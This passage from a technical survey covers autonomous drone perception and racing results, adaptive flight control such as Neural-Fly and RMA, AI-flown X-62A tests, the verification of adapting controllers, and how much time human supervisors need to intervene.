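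*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) tested the theory by flying a quadcopter at constant speed toward a single pole. The paper also corrected the theory to account for rotation, which adds to the delay because a quadcopter has to rotate before it can accelerate sideways. The researchers ran the test with perfect information about the pole and again with distances estimated from a stereo camera, to separate the effect of delay from that of sensing errors.

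Radar experiments suggest that range and agility are the main limits on safe speed. Mandaokar and Rinner measured 75 milliseconds from the first detection of a thrown ball to the command to avoid it. Processing a radar frame took about 14 milliseconds, and most of the remaining time was spent collecting enough readings to be sure that the ball was a threat. The manoeuvre then took 0.33 seconds. The drone avoided the ball in all 20 tethered indoor flights and in all 39 outdoor attempts, with closing speeds of up to 14.6 metres per second. However, each test used a single ball on a clear path, and radar performs worst in clutter.

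Event cameras also have a weakness at low speed, where flight is usually safer. In *Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor* (2024), the drone was more likely to collide with stationary obstacles at one metre per second than at five, probably because a slow-moving camera detects little change in brightness and so produces few signals. Slowing down, the natural response to uncertainty, could therefore make this drone's perception worse. *EVDodgeNet* (Sanket, Parameshwara and colleagues, 2019) dodged moving objects in 70% of trials, including objects of unknown shape and a test in low light. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) converts event data directly into control commands without estimating the drone's position, and its drone also avoided obstacles in low light. This is possible because avoiding an obstacle requires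 only its position relative to the drone.

### Racing against human champions

Drone racing tests sensing, estimation and control together at very high speeds. Human pilots steer the drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show live video from it. An autonomous drone must do the same with on-board sensors and computers.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races in 2022 in which Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, became the first to beat human champions. The indoor track had seven square gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first drone to complete three laps won. Three champions practised on the track for a week, then raced Swift one at a time with drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta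 and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. It lost four races after colliding with its opponent, four after colliding with a gate and two because it was slower.

Swift located itself by visual-inertial odometry and corrected the drift by detecting gates and comparing them with a map of the track. A neural network trained in simulation turned the position estimate into commands. Swift took 40 milliseconds from sensing to action, while expert pilots averaged 220. It also had an inertial sensor, whereas the pilots could not feel their drones accelerate. The pilots had one technical advantage, a camera that delivered 120 images a second, compared with 30 for Swift's.

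The Zurich team had raced in its own laboratory and used an external motion-capture system to collect training data. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League set stricter conditions. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, and allowed no external positioning aid at any stage. The track filled a large hall and had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. After a time trial for the autonomous drones, the best of them raced the best human pilots in a knockout tournament of two-lap races.

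MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won both. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a top speed of 28.23 metres per second, just over 100 km/h, and a fastest time of 16.56 seconds. The drone beat three former world champions in a row, but the results list no finishing times for them in those heats, or for either drone in the final. Those heats are therefore poor evidence of how much faster the drone was. Other heats are better evidence, since the fastest time in them by a human finalist or semi-finalist was 19.71 seconds. Software mattered greatly even among the autonomous drones. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entrant, which reached 43.2 km/h in the same time trial.

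The Delft team traded reliability for speed. Its most cautious controller completed 88% of 43 flights, while the faster one that won the time trial completed five of seven. Crashes also bent the flexible camera mount by a degree or two. A two-degree error misplaces a gate ten metres away by 35 centimetres, almost half the distance from the middle of the opening to its edge. After each crash, the team flew a slow lap and used software to adjust the assumed camera angle until the predicted gate outlines matched the images.

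Human pilot Minchan Kim won the January 2026 rematch against the autonomous drone of the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research centre. Fast Company Middle East reports that they had won four races each when the drone struck a gate in the ninth. The institute's drone had flown the event's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. Autonomous racers can match or exceed the best pilots' speed, and so far they lose mostly by crashing.

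### What a known course leaves untested

On a known course, a drone plans its path through gates whose positions it has stored and uses its camera mainly to correct its estimate of where it is, so it doesn't have to detect obstacles in time to stop. In one Delft flight, this let a drone cover more than 25 metres without a usable image, which it could not have done among unfamiliar obstacles. Interference had corrupted 75% of the images, and the drone passed through one gate before crashing into the next.

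The Abu Dhabi race was less controlled than Swift's laboratory, and DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, presents the win as a success outside controlled conditions. But the teams had track maps and training data in advance, according to *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by MRS, one of the competing groups. Human racers also prepare, and Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, writes that Kim knew the course by heart. The races compare pilots and machines fairly at the same task, but they are much weaker evidence of how either would cope with an unfamiliar forest.

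After Swift's victory, Guido de Croon of the Delft laboratory said that a system able to win in any racing environment would have to cope with wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*. His own team's later winner did not address many of these problems. It flew indoors, and its vision software relied on the gates being rectangular. In the 2025 race with four autonomous drones, it flew into a slower drone ahead because it had no means of detecting it. By January 2026 the same laboratory had won a multi-drone race, so that gap may be closing.

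The AI Grand Prix, a drone competition founded by the American defence company Anduril, hid the positions of the gates from the teams. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes the semi-final in California, where 15 of some 3,000 registered teams competed with identical drones. One team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team programmed its drone to find one gate, pass carefully through it and only then look for the next. The team finished ninth and qualified for the final. The account comes from that team and covers only a couple of flights, but it fits the stopping formula, since a drone that has to find out where things are must slow down or risk a crash.

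Finding a gate is still easier than interpreting an ordinary street. *Decisions from the Air* (2026), from the German government's innovation agency SPRIND, describes a contest in which drones without satellite navigation have to drop a parcel by a red bicycle at a given house number, or search woodland for a casualty described by shirt colour. These tasks require a drone to recognise things from a description, and a fast lap time is not evidence that it can.

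### Why a confident wrong estimate is worse than a missing one

Fog, rain, snow and low sun mostly shorten the range at which a vehicle can detect objects. If fog cuts the range from 40 metres to 10, a drone with a latency of 0.1 seconds has to slow from 27 to 13 metres per second. This is manageable as long as the software detects the loss of range. The danger is that a simple obstacle detector may give the same output when fog blocks its view as when the path is clear, so the drone may keep its speed when it should slow down.

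Unfamiliar objects cause a similar problem. A network trained to recognise cars, people and trees may treat a fallen crane as background, or label it as whichever of these it most resembles. Its confidence score is little help, because designers set and test the score on familiar kinds of object. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in Swift, whose perception could fail if the track looked different from the way it did in training.

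An adversary can cause such errors deliberately. Researchers have shown that printed patterns can make a network misread a sign or overlook an object that a person would recognise at once. False satellite signals can make a receiver calculate a position that is precise and consistent but wrong. Jamming is easier to handle because the receiver stops producing positions, and the software can switch to its other sensors.

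Suppose a drone's visual odometry gives its true position, with an uncertainty of one metre, while a satellite receiver picking up false signals places it 50 metres further east, with a stated uncertainty of half a metre. A Kalman filter weights each source by one over the square of its uncertainty, so the false position gets four times the weight of the true one. The combined estimate is 40 metres off, and its stated uncertainty is smaller than that of either source. The position controller then flies the drone 40 metres in the wrong direction to correct an error that doesn't exist. If the receiver had delivered nothing, the estimate would have stayed about right and its uncertainty would have grown slowly, giving the software a reason to slow down.

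Cross-checking catches this case easily. If both stated uncertainties were correct, the two positions should differ by about a metre, so a gap of 50 metres means at least one source is wrong. Most filters discard a measurement that lies too far from the prediction. But the comparison doesn't identify the faulty source. If the drone's own estimate had been wrong, the same rule would have kept discarding the correct satellite position.

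MonoRace dealt with this problem when its accelerometer failed. In the hardest turns, thrust and vibration exceeded the sensor's limit of 16 times gravity, and the filter accepted the wildly wrong readings that resulted. Two of four flights crashed. Bahnam and colleagues then added a check against a mathematical model of the drone, which predicts acceleration from the motor speeds. When the sensor's and model's values differed by too much, the filter used the model's. It also increased its uncertainty estimate for the drone's position and orientation, so that it would give more weight to the camera and not reject a correct image because of an earlier error. All three later flights succeeded. Seven flights are too few to establish a success rate, but the team also ran the data from the earlier crashes through the corrected filter, which tracked the drone's real path into the gate.

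The model needed no extra hardware, and it worked because it did not share the accelerometer's fault. Fog would blind two identical cameras at once, and their readings would still agree, whereas a camera and a radar seldom fail for the same reason. Three independent sources allow a majority decision. Even then, an error that grows slowly can stay below the alarm threshold at each comparison, and a tighter threshold makes the system discard more good data.

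When the sources disagree and the software cannot tell which is right, a multicopter can slow to a speed that suits the range it can still trust. If that range is five metres, the speed is about nine metres per second. The multicopter can also stop and hover if it still has a sound estimate of its own motion. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so it has to turn or climb away while the uncertainty lasts.

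## How on-board adaptation works and why it is hard to verify

A drone with a perfect position estimate can still miss its path, because its controller also relies on assumptions about the vehicle. A chipped propeller produces less thrust than assumed, and a parcel under the frame makes every manoeuvre slower. On-board adaptation corrects for such differences during operation. Engineers use "adaptation" to mean four different things.

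| Kind of adaptation | What changes during operation | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting control parameters | A few numbers in the controller | The controller's form |
| Replanning a route | The path | The planning software |
| Inferring hidden conditions | An internal estimate of, say, load or friction | Every weight in the neural network |
| Changing the learned model | The network's weights | The training procedure |

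Replanning and simple parameter adjustment are in everyday use. The Perseverance rover replans its path around rocks, and common autopilots such as PX4 correct for a steady wind. The other two kinds of adaptation appear mostly in experiments. A single vehicle can combine several kinds. The quadcopter in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) detects a failed rotor, changes how it controls the remaining ones and replans its path. It kept flying through cluttered rooms and unfamiliar forest.

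### From the tracking error to adaptive control

The tracking error is the gap between where a vehicle is and where it should be. If a hovering drone's controller pushes back with 10 newtons for every metre of error, and a steady wind pushes with 2 newtons, the drone settles 20 centimetres downwind, where the two forces balance. Doubling the controller's response would halve the error, but because of delays in the sensors and motors, too strong a response makes a drone oscillate.

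The usual remedy is an integral term, which adds up the error over time and pushes harder the longer the error lasts. Once this term supplies the missing 2 newtons, the drone returns to its place. But the term builds up slowly, and it is wrong again whenever the drone turns or speeds up, because the force changes.

Adaptive control instead uses a model of how the force depends on the vehicle's motion:

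estimated force = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The φ terms, called basis functions, are fixed functions of the motion, such as the speed or its square. The coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on are unknown, and the software updates its estimates of them in flight. The controller then cancels the estimated force before it causes an error.

The software can learn from two errors. One is the tracking error. The other is the prediction error: the software knows the thrust and measures the acceleration, so it can calculate the force that the air must have exerted and compare it with the model's estimate. With one coefficient, and leaving out the weights, a rule that uses both is

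rate of change of a = g·φ·(measured force − a·φ) + g·φ·s − λ·a

Here s combines the errors in position and velocity, and g sets the speed of adaptation. The last term pulls the coefficient toward zero, which keeps it from drifting when the data contain no information about it. A hovering drone, for example, produces no data about drag at high speed.

A large g makes adaptation fast but also amplifies sensor noise. A further risk is that the controller's commands affect the motion from which it learns. One of the three X-15 rocket planes had a controller that adjusted its own gains, which set how strongly it responded. In November 1967 the aircraft went into a spin at high altitude. It recovered from the spin but began to oscillate in pitch, and the controller kept its gain high when it should have reduced it. The aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

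### Neural-Fly

Choosing good basis functions by hand is hard because the airflow around a tilted quadcopter in wind is complicated. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to learn the functions before the flight.

The Caltech team flew a 2.6-kilogram quadcopter along random paths in a wind tunnel, for two minutes in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. At each of the 36,000 data points, they calculated the force that the standard physics model did not account for. They then trained the network so that one set of basis functions fitted these forces in all six winds, and only the coefficients changed from wind to wind.

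A drone leans into the wind, so the network could have used the lean as a shortcut to identify which of the six winds was blowing. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to identify the wind from the first network's basis functions, and trained the first to make that difficult. Training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

In flight the network stays fixed, and the software updates only 12 coefficients, 50 times a second, on a computer the size of a credit card. O'Connell and colleagues said they did not update the whole network because doing so was too slow to keep up with the control loop and could produce unpredictable outputs that made the drone unstable.

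The test path was a figure-eight, 2.5 metres wide, with a lap time of 6.28 seconds. The table gives the mean tracking error in centimetres for four of the controllers. INDI is an established adaptive method that estimates the disturbing force from recent measurements, without a model of how that force depends on the motion.

| Wind (m/s) | Integral term | INDI | Neural-Fly's update rule without the network | Neural-Fly |
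| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

O'Connell and colleagues report that Neural-Fly's error was, on average, 66% lower than with the integral term and 35% lower than with INDI. Its advantage over INDI shrank from 54% in still air to 14% in the strongest wind, which was twice as fast as any in the training data. The learned functions still helped outside the conditions they were trained on, but much less.

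A version whose network was trained on a different drone, about half the weight, did nearly as well. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres.

### Fixed networks that infer hidden conditions

A legged robot that steps onto oil must respond within a fraction of a second, without falling over repeatedly to collect data. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) therefore moved all the learning into simulation.

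The researchers first trained a walking policy, a network that turns the robot's state into commands for its joints. In simulation, the policy also received the true load, friction, motor strength and terrain height, compressed into eight numbers. A real robot doesn't have these values, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. If the robot commands a step and the leg moves less than usual, the load may be heavier or the motor weaker. On the robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second, and neither network changes.

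In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimate, 52.1% without it, and 76.2% when given the true values. The real robot, a 12-kilogram four-legged machine, carried loads up to its own weight, although the training loads went no higher than 6 kilograms. It crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs and got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70%. It had no camera, and sudden drops or several blocked legs could still make it fall.

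Neural-Fly's coefficients carry information from the whole flight, whereas RMA's estimate depends only on the last half second. RMA therefore discards a bad estimate quickly, but it also loses any useful earlier information.

Newer systems extend this approach to vehicles that the designers never modelled. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadcopter, and then trained a single network of 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. The network has an internal memory that stores information about the drone it is flying. It flew ten real quadcopters weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, propellers and autopilots, and adapted to each within milliseconds. One had a flexible frame, unlike anything in training. *LocoFormer* (2025) does something similar for legged and wheeled robots, including ones with damaged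 limbs. Its memory is long enough for it to fall, start again and walk better on the next attempt, which is useful for a small robot but much less so for an aircraft.

### Learning during the flight

A network that adapts by inference may fail in conditions far outside its training. The alternative is to continue training in flight. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning on the Fly*. Every three seconds, their software updated a model of the difference between predicted and measured motion. Every five seconds, it retrained the control policy in a simulator corrected by that model.

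In simulated hovering under a strong, steady push, the adapting policy had a mean error of 10.5 centimetres, compared with 23.1 for a rival method's fixed policy. The push was outside the range the fixed policy had been trained on, and the drone using that policy crashed when it had to follow a path. Within that range, the fixed policy did about as well, and sometimes better. In real flights, the team attached a stand that raised a drone's mass from 190 to 260 grams and aimed a fan at the drone. The adapting policy compensated within two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds, and the original policy has to keep the drone in the air until then.

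In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), Ren, Zhu and colleagues at the same Zurich laboratory also let the software set the drone's speed. The drone flew a set path faster and faster as long as the predicted tracking error stayed below a limit. In about 100 seconds of flight, its top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. The researchers then clipped the propeller tips and added a 60-gram load to the 192-gram drone. The error fell sharply after one update, and the software found a new, lower top speed. However, the system uses any improvement in its model to fly faster, which leaves less room for the model to be wrong.

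Neither Zurich system ran entirely on the drone. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and the learning ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. Slower vehicles have adapted fully on board. Imperial College London's *New AI method helps human operators regain control of vehicles* describes FLAIR, which updates its internal model every 225 milliseconds using only the vehicle's own computer. The researchers tested it on tracked vehicles that slipped on uneven ground.

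FLAIR and a system for uncrewed boats from Aurora Flight Sciences both took part in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, the boats were in the safe zone 63% of the time under manual control, 82% when the software assisted and 94% when it guided them.

### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that machine-learning agents, which had flown only simulated F-16s, first controlled the real aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023, they flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

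The programme made 21 test flights in those ten months. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first, then nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

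The two pilots in the X-62A monitored its systems, switched between agents and could independently disconnect the AI, but they never had to take over (Defense News, 2024). The Air Force would not disclose who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. The dogfights are therefore evidence that a learned agent can fly such manoeuvres without a pilot having to intervene, but not that it fights better than a person.

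The published accounts of the X-62A describe engineers changing its software between flights, and none describes an agent learning in the air. The aircraft is therefore an example of how to test learned software that people keep revising.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The gap in sensing has since narrowed. In April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler describes a parallel series of tests that put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft. In July, Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests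 for modified F-16s* that testing had begun on further F-16s that AI agents can fly.

### Why test results lose their force

The case that adaptation undermines testing runs as follows:

1. A test shows how one version of a system behaved in a sample of conditions.
2. An adapting system changes after the test, in ways that depend on what it encounters.
3. The version in operation may therefore differ from the tested one, and the more it differs, the weaker the evidence becomes.

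Even when a system does not adapt, tests prove less than people tend to assume. If it completes n independent trials without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred flights without a failure rule out a rate above 1%. The X-62A's 21 flights without a takeover rule out only a rate above about 13%, and that calculation assumes the software was the same on every flight.

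Changing the controller can also greatly shift the limits of safe operation. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), researchers flew quadcopters with damaged propellers. With one flight controller, a pilot could no longer hover once 30% of a propeller was damaged. A drone with another controller hovered with up to 55% damage, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to the controller.

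One can correctly object to the second step that the program doing the adapting never changes. Neural-Fly's update rule is the same at the end of a flight as at the start, and only the numbers in its memory differ. Verification is hard because the tests have to cover every state that the memory can reach. They have to cover eight numbers computed from half a second of data for RMA, and 12 coefficients for Neural-Fly. The policy that Ren and colleagues retrain in flight has more than 65,000 adjustable weights.

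When a propeller breaks, the vehicle is no longer the one that was tested, so earlier tests of a fixed controller are out of date too. DARPA (2021) noted a similar problem when it launched the programme that later tested FLAIR: people add equipment to military vehicles, which shifts their safe operating limits in ways the designers did not anticipate. The argument against adaptation is therefore strongest in ordinary conditions, where a fixed controller would have been good enough.

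Designers can limit what may change. If each of Neural-Fly's 12 coefficients has a minimum and a maximum, a simulator can test all 4,096 combinations of those extremes. The Caltech team also limited how sharply the network's output can change with its input. But testing the extremes doesn't cover every sequence of changes in between, and 65,000 weights would have far too many combinations to test. Tight limits may also prevent the large correction that an emergency requires.

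A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. O'Connell and colleagues proved that Neural-Fly's tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

C₁ × model error + C₂ × measurement noise + C₃ × (λ × size of the coefficients + their rate of change)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The model error is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce. The proof guarantees that the tracking error stays bounded if these quantities do, but it cannot say how large the model error will be in a wind or with a fault that nobody has measured. It also assumes that the motors can deliver the force the controller asks for, and O'Connell and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour near the motors' limits needs more research. And a small tracking error means only that the drone follows its path closely, even if the path leads into a wall.

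Run-time assurance avoids the need to understand the adapting controller by having a simple, verified monitor take over before the vehicle breaks a safety limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such a monitor on the X-62A. In September 2024 it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately flew at the limits. Because a human was flying, the tests did not show how the monitor would perform with a learning agent. A monitor also needs to predict whether the vehicle can still recover. If damage has reduced the available thrust or turning power, a monitor that bases its prediction on the intact aircraft will take over too late. A monitor can also enforce only the limits that someone thought to specify.

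The remaining option is to test again after every change, as the X-62A team could do between flights, but this is impossible when the changes happen in the air. FLAIR updates its model every 225 milliseconds, which produces 16,000 versions an hour. Software could test each version in a simulator before using it, and the system of Ren and colleagues does something close to this when it checks the predicted error before speeding up. But the prediction comes from a model learned on the same flight, and the researchers note that this model rests on the least information near the drone's limits, where a check matters most.

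Engineers can also let the system learn in flight but use the new version only after testing it on the ground. The version that flies has then been tested, but it cannot adapt to a propeller that breaks mid-flight. The X-62A had two pilots aboard who could disconnect the agent if everything else failed. An unmanned aircraft has at most a remote supervisor, who has to notice the problem over a data link while the aircraft keeps moving.

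## How much time a human supervisor needs

A remote supervisor can prevent an accident only if there is time to act. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of a situation and the last moment at which an intervention still helps. For a drone approaching an obstacle, the stopping distance sets that last moment. Several delays come out of the budget:

time to spare = time budget − (machine sensing + link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + taking effect)

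Machine sensing includes any extra readings the system needs before it raises an alarm. The link delay counts in both directions. The last item covers whatever happens after the command arrives, such as an aircraft rolling into a turn or an interceptor flying to its target. Some of these delays overlap, as when an operator starts to interpret a radar track that the radar is still refining. If together they exceed the budget, the supervisor cannot intervene in time.

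Understanding and deciding vary the most in how long they take, because some situations need only a reflex, a practised response to an expected signal, while others need a judgement about what the signal means and which response is right. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites a driving experiment in which people who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes an experiment in which people supervised four simulated drones and changed the drones' missions when something unexpected happened. They took 81.5 seconds on average from selecting a drone in difficulty to sending it a solution.

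Designers can let a supervisor react without deliberating in some situations by providing a stop button, but only where stopping is always safe. An air-defence operator has no safe default, since firing and holding fire can both kill people.

### Missiles, drones and automatic defences

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile flying just above the water until it comes over the horizon. For an antenna 16 metres up and a missile at 4 metres, the horizon is about 25 km away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, then takes 83 seconds to arrive, and one flying at 900 metres per second takes 28. On land, a guard who detects a small drone 500 metres away, approaching at 40 metres per second, has 12.5 seconds. If ten such drones arrive together and the guard handles them one at a time, he or she has 1.25 seconds for each.

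The operator can spend only part of this time thinking. Suppose the sensors need three seconds to confirm a track, the link and display add one, the operator takes two to notice the alarm, and the weapon needs four to aim, fire and reach its target. Together, these steps take ten seconds of the available time.

| Threat | Time to impact | Left for understanding and deciding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile at 300 m/s, detected at 25 km | 83 s | 73 s |
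| Missile at 900 m/s, detected at 25 km | 28 s | 18 s |
| One drone at 40 m/s, detected at 500 m | 12.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Ten such drones together | 1.25 s each | 0.25 s each |

A trained crew with 73 seconds can compare sensors and check whether a friendly aircraft is in the area, while a crew with 18 seconds can confirm what it already suspects. A person with 2.5 seconds can do little more than react, and a quarter of a second is about how long people take to respond to a light they are expecting. The guard could restore the 2.5 seconds by approving fire on all ten drones with one command, but then nobody would check whether one of them is friendly.

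According to CNAS (2021), a US air defence network called SAGE combined reports from radars around the continental United States from the late 1950s and showed operators which defences could intercept a target. The operators then gave the order. The armed forces later deployed weapons that could carry out a whole engagement by themselves.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence, is one of them. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) dates the proposal to 1968 and entry into service to 1980, and describes the original system as "completely autonomous". Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), a US Navy account, gives the reason as the need to respond faster than a human can. The Navy has since connected the gun to other ship systems and adapted it to defend sites on land against rockets, artillery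 shells and mortars.

In automatic control, an early version of the Phalanx gun ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers that distance in about six seconds and hits the ship about four seconds later. An operator who had to approve each engagement would therefore have about six seconds to consider up to six threats. In the Red Sea, a Phalanx destroyed a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of an American destroyer, according to National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun*. At 300 metres per second, a missile a mile away would hit the ship in about five seconds.

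Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles with a much longer range, so a person sometimes has time to decide. The crew can approve each engagement or let the system fire at any track that meets conditions the captain has approved. The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System can similarly recommend an engagement to the operator or, in automatic mode, fire weapons and launch decoys itself.

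With an automatic mode, people decide before the attack whether to switch it on, which directions it covers, what speed and heading make an object a threat, and when to hold fire. They can take hours over these decisions, but they have to predict the situation in which the weapon will fire.

The prediction can be wrong in either direction. When two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, killing 37 sailors, the ship had a working Phalanx that the crew had not activated, according to the website Military Machine. The site says the Navy then required automatic mode in combat zones. In 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy material from the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

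### Taking over from automation

Most of the data on how quickly people step in come from automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, in which drivers had to take over after a request from the car or a critical event on the road. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

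Individuals differ within each group as well as between groups. Groups with slow averages also tended to have a wide spread. A safe time budget has to cover the slowest drivers, so the mean is a poor guide to how much time to allow.

The meta-analysis also compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
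| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound are less certain because each comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

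Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. The longest average takeover time, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. These drivers may have been slow because they were being careful, checking the mirrors and adjusting their seats before taking the wheel.

Several features of the studies make people look faster than they would be on an ordinary trip. Many participants took over repeatedly and knew that another request was coming, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. On the other hand, only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may feel less urgency. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

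Takeover time also doesn't show whether the driver understands the situation, because the measurement stops at the first input. In many studies, that means turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake a tenth of the way, and a driver can do either without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane. Some experiments found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. According to one earlier review, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, while according to another, ten seconds is adequate. Both figures are well above the average takeover time.

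Liang (2025) cited the meta-analysis as showing that longer time budgets lead to slower but better takeovers. The slowing is well supported, but the meta-analysis did not measure takeover quality, and the claim of improvement comes from the earlier reviews.

Understanding is harder to measure than the time taken to press a pedal. Cummings and Mitchell recorded every mouse click but could not tell when an operator who had switched to another drone understood its situation. Researchers can instead pause a simulation without warning and ask the operator questions. *FleetScape* (2026) did this with drone pilots supervising 5, 10 and 15 drones, including during a satellite-positioning fault. The answers show whether a pilot understands the situation at that moment, but not how long they took to understand it.

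Takeover times measured in cars probably underestimate how long a remote supervisor needs. A driver is already in the vehicle and can see the road directly, while a remote supervisor may be looking at a different drone when the alarm sounds, and then sees the situation through a camera and after a delay.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

A supervisor of several drones also has to divide the time between them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They used it as their measure of autonomy. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to an acceptable level. The number of robots that one person can handle, called the fan-out, is then

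fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is seven. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can spend 10 seconds on each of the other six before the first needs help again.

Seven drones is an upper limit, because an operator with that many is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone takes up a seventh of the operator's time, so four keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five 71%. The practical limit is therefore four or five.

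The formula also assumes that drones ask for help one at a time and that the operator always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a drone spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 10 seconds reduces the fan-out in the example from seven to four, and one of 20 seconds to three.

In one test, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. Including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that assisted the operator.

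The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This saved the operator work but did not ensure that they noticed when a plan had gone wrong. The percentages are rough because only three people tested each version. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so problems arrived unusually close together. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a model that it reports is more accurate than those that use neglect time.

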